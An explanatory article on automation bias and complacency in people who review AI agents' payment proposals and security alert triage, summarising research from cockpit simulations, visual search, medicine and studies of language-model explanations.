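# Over-reliance on AI agents in security and financial decisions: automation bias and human review

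## What automation bias is and where human review fits in

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence and to check that output too little. The term comes from psychologists who studied computerised cockpits in the 1990s. Researchers have since applied it to medicine, driving and weapons systems. It now also matters for AI agents, which are systems built on AI models that carry out several steps towards a goal and act through tools, for example to send a payment or close an alert. Companies that use agents often rely on human review, in which a person checks the agent's work before, during or after the action. Automation bias is one way this safeguard fails.

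A company's accounts department might use an agent to propose supplier payments. The agent reads an invoice, matches it to a purchase order, looks up the supplier's bank details and queues a payment for a clerk to approve or reject. The company's security team might use another agent for alert triage, the first decision on a security alert. When monitoring software raises an alert, for instance because an employee's account has logged in from an unfamiliar country, the agent gathers the related records and either closes the alert as harmless or escalates it to a human analyst.

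These two agents expose their reviewers to different mistakes. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation from the system. The clerk makes one by approving a fraudulent invoice that the payment agent proposed paying, even though the purchase order doesn't match. An omission error is missing a problem because the system didn't flag it. The analyst makes one if the security agent closes an alert about a real intrusion and the analyst never sees it because nothing was escalated. If the analyst instead reads the agent's recommendation to close the alert and agrees with it, that is a commission error.

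### Where the terms come from

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003) defines automation as a device or system independently doing something that a human formerly did. By the 1990s, aircraft computers were calculating fuel-efficient routes and diagnosing faults as well as holding a course. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of computerised aircraft through simulated flights that gave them opportunities for both kinds of error. They traced automation bias to the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". On this account, the pilot uses the computer's message, or the lack of one, as a heuristic, or mental shortcut, instead of checking the other instruments.

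People also miss events when they work without a computer, so a missed event alone does not show automation bias. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that accounted for this by giving the same task to people with and without an automated aid. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pressed buttons when gauges entered a red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended responses. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters told the aided students that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

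The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while the unaided students missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though a correct gauge or map was on the same screen. They still gave more correct responses overall, 88.67 out of 100 compared with 83.68 for the unaided group. The aid's benefit when it worked outweighed the extra errors it caused when it failed, so an organisation that looked only at the average would have seen an improvement.

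The aid announced 94% of events, but the students estimated that it announced about 81%. People can therefore follow a system too readily even while underrating its reliability. The participants were undergraduates doing a simplified task, so accountants or security analysts may not make errors at the same rates. However, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that automation bias occurs in both novices and experts.

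Complacency, a closely related term, means monitoring an automated system less than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. Someone who rarely checks a very reliable system that can do little damage is therefore not complacent. Complacency concerns how much a person monitors the system, while automation bias concerns how much weight they give its output, but the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, an analyst who never opens the alerts a system has closed shows both. Parasuraman and Manzey treat them as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central part, while other researchers stress their different causes. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) describe the dispute as unresolved and use the terms interchangeably.

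Both terms describe too much reliance. Parasuraman and Riley set out a wider vocabulary in 1997, which also covers people who rely on automation too little and managers who introduce it badly:

- Use is the voluntary switching on or off of automation by the people who operate it.
- Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions.
- Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation.
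- Abuse is the automation of functions by designers and managers without due regard for the effect on human performance.

Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and when attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one event in a thousand on a company's network is malicious, and a detector flags 99% of malicious events and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 events, it will flag 99 of the 100 attacks and 999 harmless events, so only about 9% of its alarms are real. Analysts who investigate these alarms will mostly find nothing, and they may start to ignore a detector that catches nearly every attack. Designers who don't consider how rare attacks are when they set the detector's threshold will unintentionally produce this result.

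Abuse concerns the organisation's decisions about automation more than the operator's use of it. Parasuraman and Riley observed that it tends to make the human's role a by-product of the automation, and that it can encourage both misuse and disuse. For example, a clerk may be left with only the tasks a payment agent cannot do and a button for approving its work. If the clerk then approves a fraudulent invoice, the job's design is part of the explanation.

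### What an AI agent adds

The aid in Skitka's experiment only made recommendations, so a wrong one had no effect unless a student pressed a button. An AI agent with permission to close security alerts can act on its own judgement. If it wrongly dismisses an intrusion, the alert closes at once and stays closed unless an analyst steps in.

An agent also works through a chain of steps, each depending on the earlier ones. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete twenty steps without a mistake only about 82% of the time. The person at the end of the chain usually sees only the result. A payment proposal may show the correct amount and supplier name even though the agent took the bank details from a forged email several steps earlier.

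This makes independent checking harder than it was in the cockpit studies. Skitka's students had gauges that did not depend on the aid, so they could spot a wrong instruction at a glance. The clerk may have only the agent's summary of the invoice, and the analyst only the log entries the agent selected. A reviewer who compares the agent's conclusion with the evidence it collected will find some faults in its reasoning, but cannot discover a document the agent never opened. The reviewer needs another source for that, such as the original records or a phone call to the supplier.

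An agent can also work faster than people can check it. Suppose the security agent closes 600 alerts a day and an analyst needs five minutes to check one properly. Checking them all would take 50 hours a day, more than six analysts could do in eight-hour shifts. The company would have to check only some of the alerts, check each one less thoroughly, or give up most of the labour it hoped to save.

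### Three points at which a person can check

A person can check an agent before it acts, while it acts or afterwards. When approval is required, the agent stops before acting and issues an approval prompt, a request for permission to take a particular action. For example, it does not send a payment until a clerk agrees. This can prevent a loss altogether, but it delays every action, including the sound ones.

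In monitoring, the analyst watches the agent as it works through a batch of alerts and steps in if something looks wrong. This avoids the delay, but it requires steady attention, a means of stopping the agent and enough time to use it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a lapse of attention in the first fatal US accident involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to remain in charge. Investigators found that the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

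Review can also happen after the agent has acted. A supervisor might pull fifty alerts closed the previous day and investigate each from the original logs. Without a queue waiting, the supervisor can take as long as each case needs, and the results show how often the agent goes wrong. How much the review helps in any single case depends on whether the action can be reversed. A closed alert is easy to reopen, though any intruder will have had a day inside the network. Money sent to a fraudster may be gone for good.

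These options correspond roughly to an older scheme in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), a framework to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. It distinguishes four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying that action out. It also uses a ten-level scale that goes back to Sheridan and William Verplank. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. Human review sits in the middle of the scale. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves, which is how an approval prompt works. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action, which resembles monitoring with a stop button. From level 7 the computer acts first and the person learns of it later, if at all, so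 review can only happen afterwards.

The match is loose because the scale describes one decision and an agent makes many. The four functions still help to show what a statement such as "a human approves every payment" leaves out. The payment agent may need permission to make the payment, yet gather and analyse the information without supervision. The clerk then controls the last function and depends on the agent for the earlier ones. Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. A clerk who used to compare invoices with purchase orders now judges whether a finished comparison looks right, which is a different skill.

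### When accepting a wrong output is over-reliance

An agent's proposal can be right or wrong, and the reviewer can accept or reject it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent is right** | Correct acceptance: a valid payment goes out, or a harmless alert stays closed | Under-reliance: a valid payment is held up, or an analyst spends an hour on a harmless alert |
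| **Agent is wrong** | Over-reliance, if the reviewer could have known better: a fraudster receives the money, or an intrusion goes unnoticed | Correct rejection: the payment stops, or the analyst reopens the alert |

Over-reliance is accepting the system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Three rates describe how often these outcomes occur. The error rate is the share of the agent's proposed actions that are wrong. The detection rate is the share of those errors the reviewer catches, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound actions the reviewer blocks.

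Suppose the payment agent proposes 1,000 payments, of which 2% are wrong, and the clerk catches 60% of the wrong payments but also blocks 5% of the sound ones. The clerk stops 12 of the 20 wrong payments, lets 8 through, and blocks 49 of the 980 sound ones, which makes 943 correct decisions. A colleague who approved everything without reading it would make 980. Counting correct decisions therefore favours the colleague who did no checking, so any fair comparison has to include the costs of wrong and delayed payments.

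The word "appropriate" has two meanings in this literature. Romeo and Conti call reliance appropriate when people rely on automation that gives accurate information and do not rely on it when the information is inaccurate. This definition depends on the outcome of each case. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), start from calibration, which is how closely a person's trust matches what the system can do. People overtrust a system when their trust exceeds its capabilities and distrust it when their trust falls short of them. As an example of overtrust, Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a malfunctioning navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Their example of distrust is paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

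A reviewer who has no further evidence can over-rely on an agent in one of these two senses but not the other. Suppose a clerk knows that the agent is right 98% of the time but can see nothing that distinguishes the good proposals from the bad. Approving every proposal is a well-calibrated response to those odds, but it lets through every wrong payment. Judged by outcomes alone, the clerk has over-relied 20 times in 1,000, although reading the screen more carefully would not have helped.

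Accepting a wrong output shows over-reliance only if the reviewer could have known better. Suppose a fraudster has altered a supplier's bank details in the company's own records, and the invoice matches those records. A clerk who can see only the invoice and the records has no grounds for rejecting the payment. But if the screen also shows that the account number changed two days ago, or if company rules require a phone call after any such change, the clerk had a way to find out and did not use it. In the first case, the company has to give the clerk better evidence, while in the second it has to find out why the clerk ignored the evidence available. The students in Skitka's experiment could have known better, because they could see the gauges and knew they were accurate.

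The same caution applies to rejections and to lucky successes. An analyst who reopens a harmless alert because the login looked suspicious has made a reasonable decision, even though it turned out to be unnecessary. A clerk who approves a valid payment without looking at it has reached the right outcome, but would have approved a fraudulent payment the same way.

Approvals are also weak evidence of what a reviewer thinks of the agent. Lee and See define trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and they point out that factors such as workload and lack of time affect whether trust leads to reliance. A clerk with 200 proposals to clear before the bank's cut-off may approve them all despite serious doubts about the agent. Telling that clerk to be more sceptical would change little, because the clerk already has doubts but lacks the time to act on them.

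## Why people stop watching a system that is usually right

Reviewers check too little partly because they lack time. People also watch a system less closely after it has worked well for a while, even when they know it sometimes fails, and this leads to omission errors.

### How attention moves away

Suppose an analyst supervises a security agent and also writes incident reports. In the first week, the analyst opens many of the alerts the agent closed and finds it was right every time. Each check takes five minutes and the reports have deadlines, so the analyst opens fewer alerts each week. One day the agent closes an alert about a real intrusion, and the analyst doesn't open it. Nothing on the screen reveals the mistake, so the analyst has no reason to check more the next day.

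Parasuraman and Manzey's model in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* explains this drop in monitoring as a shift of attention. The size of the shift depends on the system's reliability and consistency, the person's attitude to automation and the other work competing for attention. Competing work matters a great deal, since the studies they reviewed found complacency when people had manual tasks to do alongside the automated one. Attention can also lapse while a person is looking at the screen. For example, an analyst may open a closed alert and scroll through the log but take in very little of it.

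While the system works, paying less attention to it does no visible harm and frees time for other tasks. In the model, this encourages the person to pay even less attention, and the trend reverses only when they notice a failure. Someone who has stopped looking is unlikely to notice one, so the habit can last a long time.

### Experiments with steady and varying reliability

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested parts of this sequence with a simplified flight simulation. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick, kept fuel tanks at a set level, and watched four gauges for readings that drifted out of range.

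In the first of two experiments, a computer took over one of the three tasks for ten minutes at a time. People tracked the target and watched the gauges better when the computer was handling one of the other tasks, although this benefit shrank with practice. They paid limited attention to the automated task. The computer occasionally made small errors, and participants later reported noticing 50% of them in the tracking task, 40% in gauge monitoring and 25% in fuel management. These figures are only a rough guide to attention, because participants reported from memory and may have forgotten some errors they had noticed.

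In the second experiment, the computer handled the gauges throughout. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. The computer corrected most of them, and the participant had ten seconds to catch each of the others. Twenty-four adults took part, and the researchers told them that the computer was not completely reliable. For half of them, its reliability never changed. It corrected either 14 faults in every block (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%). For the other half, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Both halves therefore had equally reliable automation on average, across the blocks in which the computer was working.

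The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but the group with varying reliability caught more of the computer's misses in every later block. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. The researchers then switched the automation off for the last twenty minutes to simulate a complete breakdown. The constant-reliability group improved but still did not catch up.

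Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported the same advantage for varying reliability in a 1993 journal paper. They also found that people detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whether or not the reliability varied. So the failures were easy enough to see, but people missed them when other tasks competed for their attention.

In the 1992 report's constant-reliability group, people whose computer missed seven faults in every block did not do significantly better than people whose computer missed two. The consistency of the computer's performance seems to have mattered more than its quality. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted an effect of consistency from the work of the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they repeatedly encounter it in the same form. But each subgroup had only six people, and the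 experiment did not test anything like a payment agent that is right 98% of the time. It gives good evidence that unchanging performance weakens monitoring, but much less evidence about the effect of higher reliability alone.

An agent's reliability can also change after its reviewer has formed a view of it. For example, a supplier might adopt a new invoice format that the payment agent often misreads without showing an error. Tan and colleagues call this "silent reliability degradation". The reviewer has to infer the change from a few scattered mistakes while doing other work, and may take weeks to notice it if they rarely check.

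### Why people miss rare errors

Visual search experiments offer more direct evidence about rarity. People look at one picture after another and say whether each contains a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), observers missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

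Two changes in behaviour could produce this result. People who rarely find a target seem to give up each search sooner, and they also seem to demand stronger evidence before they report one (Cox, 2026, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*). The second change reduces false alarms as well as correct detections, so the observer does not get worse at everything.

Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that many misses of rare targets happen because people get used to pressing the "absent" key and press it again just as they notice the target. They asked twenty young adults to search 1,400 pictures for tools and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer. People without the correction key missed 10% of targets when half the pictures contained one and 31% when 2% did. People who had the key missed 4% and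 10%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Other evidence suggests that haste is only part of the explanation. Eye-tracking research described in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that people look directly at fewer objects in each picture as targets become rarer, and a correction key cannot help someone who never looked at the target. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group to reduce the effect, one of which forced people to respond more slowly but did not raise detection. Fleck and Mitroff replied that the delay may have been too short to break the habit, or that watching the clock may have become a distracting second task.

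A recent experiment suggests that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among letter Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and in 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked whether the person had been thinking about the task or about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most analyses the target's rarity did little to improve the prediction of misses once mind wandering was included. The researchers still concluded that rarity probably has some direct effect, because the competing statistical models fitted almost equally well and attention alone would be hard to reconcile with twenty years of earlier findings.

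Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that trained screeners, like volunteers in laboratories, miss rare targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar findings for radiologists and for drivers watching for hazards. Very rare targets may be especially easy to miss. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by players of a baggage-screening game in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those in fewer than 0.15%.

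How far these findings apply to office work depends on how the reviewer works. Comparing an invoice with a purchase order is a different task from scanning a picture for a shape. Fleck and Mitroff noted that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and that one large study had found no significant effect of rarity on their accuracy, although later research found one. The experiments most closely resemble human review when a reviewer handles hundreds of similar items, spends a few seconds on each and can't easily reopen a decision.

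### Why a better agent can have a worse reviewer

As an agent improves, it makes fewer wrong proposals, and the search experiments suggest that its reviewer will catch a smaller share of them. This can happen even if the reviewer stays fully attentive, because the same warning sign is less likely to indicate a real error when errors are rare.

Suppose a clerk reviews payments prepared by an AI agent, and sending a wrong payment costs 20 times as much as needlessly holding a sound one. The clerk should then hold a payment if the chance that it is wrong is above 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. The clerk notices an unusual reference number, which is ten times as common on wrong payments as on sound ones. If the agent is wrong 2% of the time, the unusual reference raises the chance of an error to about 17%, so the clerk should hold the payment. If a new version of the agent is wrong only 0.2% of the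 time, the same reference raises the chance to about 2%, so the clerk should approve the payment. The clerk will now miss some errors that were worth stopping before, which is the right choice unless a further check takes little effort.

A lower detection rate does not necessarily mean greater losses. In the earlier example, 8 of the agent's 20 wrong payments per 1,000 got past the clerk. Suppose that the new version makes only 2 errors per 1,000 and that the clerk's detection rate halves from 60% to 30%. On average 1.4 wrong payments will then go out. The share of all payments that are wrong and get past the reviewer is:

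error rate × (1 − detection rate)

The old agent got 2% of payments wrong and the clerk missed 40% of those errors, so 0.8% of all payments were wrong and still went through. Any new agent with an error rate below 0.8% will let fewer wrong payments through, even if the clerk catches none of them. Losses could still rise if the remaining errors are larger, such as a few expensive frauds that deceive both the agent and the clerk.

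The clerk's own contribution shrinks much more, from 12 wrong payments stopped per 1,000 to 0.6. A manager who assumes that the clerk still catches 60% of errors will overestimate the protection that review provides. At 200 proposals a day, the new agent makes an error about every two and a half days, but the clerk catches one only about every eight days. A clerk who judged the agent by those catches alone would put its error rate at 0.06%, less than a third of the true rate, and might check even less.

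### Long watches and sudden takeovers

People can also get worse at detecting problems within a single shift. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and respond whenever it made a double jump. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and they disagree about its cause. Some think monotonous work gives people too little to do, so their minds drift. Others think sustained watching is hard and uses up a limited capacity for attention. On the second view, someone who looks idle while watching an agent may be getting tired.

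These findings apply better to some kinds of human review than to others. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signal in a classic vigilance experiment soon disappears, whereas a screening image stays in view until the observer moves on. The steps in a live feed of an agent's work also disappear, so an analyst can miss a bad one by looking away at the wrong moment. When a clerk works through a queue of approval prompts, each proposal stays on the screen, as a screening image does, so the bigger danger is that the clerk moves on too soon.

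People have difficulty taking over a task that a machine has been doing for them, which researchers call the "out-of-the-loop problem." Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied it in 1995 with an expert system, an early kind of AI program, that helped people with a navigation task. After the system failed, slower decisions were associated with poorer situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening and understanding what it means. People kept more of this awareness when they had more control over the decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of its loss was the shift from actively working through information to passively receiving it.

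Suppose a security agent investigates an intrusion for forty steps and then reports that it cannot continue. An analyst who had done the investigation would know which computers had been ruled out and why, but one who only watched has to reconstruct this from the log while the intruder is still active. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that today's agents create this problem. It cites research in which developers supervising coding agents became distant from the code they had to review, which may be one reason defects get past them.

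### Losing the practice that supervision needs

The out-of-the-loop problem concerns a person's grasp of the current situation. In her 1983 essay "Ironies of Automation", the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower loss, the loss of skill. Designers automate the routine parts of a job and leave people the cases the machine can't handle. Those cases are usually harder and demand more skill, but people build and maintain that skill by doing the routine work they no longer do. Bainbridge added that the first supervisors of an automated plant have an advantage over their successors because they once ran the plant by hand.

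Accounts staff could lose their skills in the same way. A clerk who has matched invoices by hand for ten years knows what a particular supplier's bills usually look like and may spot a forgery at once. After a few years of approving the agent's matches, that knowledge will fade or go out of date. A new clerk who has only approved the agent's matches may never acquire it.

It is less certain how quickly this happens with AI. Mitchell and colleagues gather evidence from several fields that heavy use of automation weakens people's skills and critical thinking, and they conclude that oversight "degrades the overseer". But their position paper doesn't measure how much these abilities decline in people who review agents, and some of the evidence it cites comes from rather different activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot.

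Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopy at several Polish centres where doctors had begun to use AI routinely to help them spot growths that can turn into cancer. When doctors worked without AI, they detected growths in a smaller share of colonoscopies after this change than before it, as Bainbridge's argument would lead us to expect. But the study was observational and compared two periods, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the difference. The lower detection rate also does not show that the doctors had lost skill. They may have been just as able to recognise a growth but searched less carefully because they had come to expect the computer to point it out.

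### When it is reasonable to check less

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to the way researchers used the word "complacency", because a missed failure is not enough to show that a person was complacent. Nobody can watch everything, and time spent on a system that almost never fails is taken from systems that fail more often, so a sensible person will check a reliable system less. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures, because they will sometimes be looking elsewhere when one occurs.

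The security team's agent closes 600 alerts a day, and an analyst with five hours for checking can open 60 of them. If nothing marks the risky ones, the analyst will miss at least 90% of the agent's wrong closures on average, even if each check is perfect. An analyst who had time to check all 600 but opened only 60 would have the same detection rate, so a manager can't tell from that rate alone which analyst is complacent.

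To show that people are complacent, an experiment has to establish how often they should check, given how often the system fails, how much harm a missed failure does and their other tasks. It then has to measure how often they actually check, for example by tracking their eyes or recording which files they open, and show that they check less than they should. Their detection rate still matters because it shows how many failures people miss when they check too little.

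The 1992 experiment meets this standard only in part. The researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel tanks, and the report mentions no penalty for missing a fault, so participants had no clear basis for deciding how much attention to give the gauges. Those who largely ignored the gauges could claim they were following instructions. Results from the group with varying reliability weaken that claim. This group had the same instructions and equally reliable automation on average, yet it caught far more faults and did no worse at the other two tasks. The constant-reliability group could therefore probably have watched the gauges more closely without doing much worse at the other tasks. But the researchers recorded which faults people caught, not how often they looked at the gauges, so the results cannot show whether people had stopped looking or were looking without noticing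 the faults.

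## Why people accept wrong recommendations

A reviewer who makes a commission error has usually read the system's output. For example, a clerk sees a proposal to pay an invoice and approves it, although the purchase order shows a different amount. Inattention can explain why the clerk never opened the purchase order, but it is a weaker explanation if the clerk opened it and still approved the payment. A recommendation also affects which evidence people look for, how they interpret it and how much work they think the case needs.

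### Not looking, and looking without noticing

In the eighty-student cockpit experiment published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 1999, the aided students followed about 65% of the aid's wrong instructions on average, but individuals varied widely. Of the 39 aided students in Skitka's analysis, nine followed all six wrong instructions and only one followed none.

Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a computer display falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but virtually all of the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots indicated that they knew the computer's message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

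The pilots may not have looked at the other indicators, or they may have looked and given them less weight than the computer's message. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with written scenarios that showed readers both sources. Seventy students imagined flying a plane with engine trouble. The computer recommended shutting down engine 1, while the gauges pointed to engine 2. Each student made 18 choices, across which the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges varied. A choice scored +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges, and the average was 0.01. Most students followed whichever source was more reliable.

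People who can see both sources side by side seem to have no general preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had acted before looking for other evidence. But the scenarios made the comparison unusually easy, because they stated how often each source was right. A clerk rarely has such figures for an agent or a supplier database.

In two further scenarios, about a car and a nuclear power plant, either the computer or the gauges warned of a problem while the other reported that all was well. People tended to act on the warning whichever source it came from, especially if ignoring a real problem would be dangerous. Some apparent obedience to computers may therefore be a preference for acting on warnings. If so, an analyst will follow an agent's wrong advice to block an account more readily than its wrong advice to close an alert.

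*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes research in which people who checked less made more commission errors (following wrong advice), but some people made these errors even after opening enough information to see that the system was wrong. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing". A company that records only whether its clerks opened the purchase order would count these cases as proper checks.

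Telling people to check has had little effect. In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students flew the simulator alone or in pairs, and the aid gave six wrong instructions. Those told that they could verify the instructions followed an average of 3.84 wrong ones, and those told that they must verify them followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the display made no difference either. Students who had learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them did better, but they still followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, or more than two in five.

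Medical studies have compared decisions made with and without computer advice. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review centred on healthcare, pooled four studies and found that wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26% in relative terms. If clinicians got 20% of cases wrong on their own, they would get about 25% wrong with bad advice. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* cites the same review as finding that clinicians abandoned their own correct decisions for erroneous advice in 6% to 11% of cases. Neither figure is directly comparable with the students' 65%, which counts every wrong instruction they followed and has no unaided baseline.

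### When the advice comes first

Anchoring is the tendency to keep later judgements close to an initial answer or number. Suppose a security agent rates an alert as 5% likely to be a real intrusion. An analyst who finds something odd in the log may raise the estimate to 15% and close the alert. Without the agent's rating, the same analyst might have started from the log entry and arrived at 40%. People tend to adjust too little from the starting point, often stopping at the first value that seems plausible.

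Several experiments in the review by Romeo and Conti varied when people saw the advice. Agudo and colleagues found that people were significantly more likely to agree with a wrong AI assessment if they saw it before forming their own. In medical diagnosis, Cabitza and colleagues found that showing the AI's answer first improved overall accuracy but also made wrong answers more influential. When doctors judged first, some kept their initial view despite good advice, while others came to trust the AI too much after it had agreed with them.

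Time pressure makes people rely more on an AI's suggestion. Cao and colleagues limited how long people could study a case before the suggestion appeared and how long they had to decide afterwards. The suggestion had more influence when people had less time to decide, while more time to study the case beforehand led them to trust their own judgement. The effect also varied by task, with people better at resisting wrong suggestions in spatial reasoning. Having people record their own answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes them think about a case before they can accept the system's answer.

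People can also anchor on their first impression of a system. Nourani and colleagues varied whether users saw a system's strengths or weaknesses first. Users who saw its strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. If a company first tries a payment agent on its simplest invoices, its clerks may therefore trust the agent too much when difficult invoices arrive.

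### Finding evidence that agrees

Once people have an answer in mind, they tend to look for evidence that supports it and to discount evidence against it. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. It can make a reviewer who does careful research more confident in a wrong answer.

In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, they first estimated which answer was more likely to be right, then read an answer from the language model GPT-4 and researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and its true accuracy was 75%. Afterwards, they were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong.

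Their final accuracy was 73% to 74%, slightly lower than if they had accepted every answer. Ten people who did the same research without seeing the model's answers scored 73%, although their individual scores varied much more. Recchia and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to confirmation bias, suggesting that people trusted the conclusion more whenever they verified any claim behind it. The topics were also difficult for non-experts, so some participants may have searched without bias but misunderstood what they found.

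The same thing could happen with a forged invoice. Suppose 2% of an agent's payment proposals are wrong, and the amount matches the purchase order on 95% of the wrong proposals and 99% of the correct ones. Confirming that the amount matches reduces the chance of an error only from 2% to 1.9%. If the clerk also confirms the supplier's name and the invoice date, the proposal will look well supported, but a competent forger would have copied those details too.

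The clerk would learn far more from a recent change of bank account. If such a change appears on 60% of wrong proposals and 1% of sound ones, finding one raises the chance of an error from 2% to 55%. Useful checks are ones that a wrong proposal would probably fail, but someone trying to confirm the agent's conclusion has little reason to look for them.

### Fluent wording and the appearance of reasoning

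Older decision aids displayed a short message or a score, but a language model can present a wrong answer in well-organised, confident prose. Readers may take the quality of the writing as a sign of accuracy. In research published in 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read language models' default explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations increased people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

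It is less clear whether fluency itself makes people accept wrong answers in professional work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this a plausible concern that the studies it found had not tested directly. Fluent explanations usually also contain arguments, so an experiment would have to vary the style while keeping the arguments the same.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, offer indirect evidence of why people accept wrong recommendations. They showed participants answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Some also saw its reasoning trace, the text the model produces before its answer, while others saw an argument for the answer that a separate model wrote afterwards. Participants found the argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases,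 compared with 56.5% for the trace, even though the second model had played no part in producing the answer.

People accepted 87% of answers when they rated the reasoning trace helpful and 36% when they did not. Their judgements were correct less often when they found the trace helpful (56%) than when they did not (67%). Feeling that they understood the reasoning was therefore a poor guide to whether the answer was right.

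### When explanations help

Companies often add explanations to AI systems so that users can spot mistakes. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether this works in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, using an AI about as accurate as the people it advised. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from a law school admission test. The AI's advice improved their performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

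Palod and colleagues ran an experiment comparing types of explanation for language-model answers. They recruited high-school graduates to judge answers to difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew some science but could rarely solve the problems themselves. Each saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

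| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Answer and full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

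Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments improve their judgement. The results only partly support this. People who saw a trace accepted far more right answers than those who saw the answer alone, but about the same share of wrong ones, so they were better at telling the two apart. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, and by less than four percentage points. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements from 25 people, so a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

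An earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues also offers some evidence that seeing both sides helps. In it, 192 people questioned a chatbot before choosing between two answers, and half of them first read arguments for both answers. That half did better when the chatbot's original answer was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

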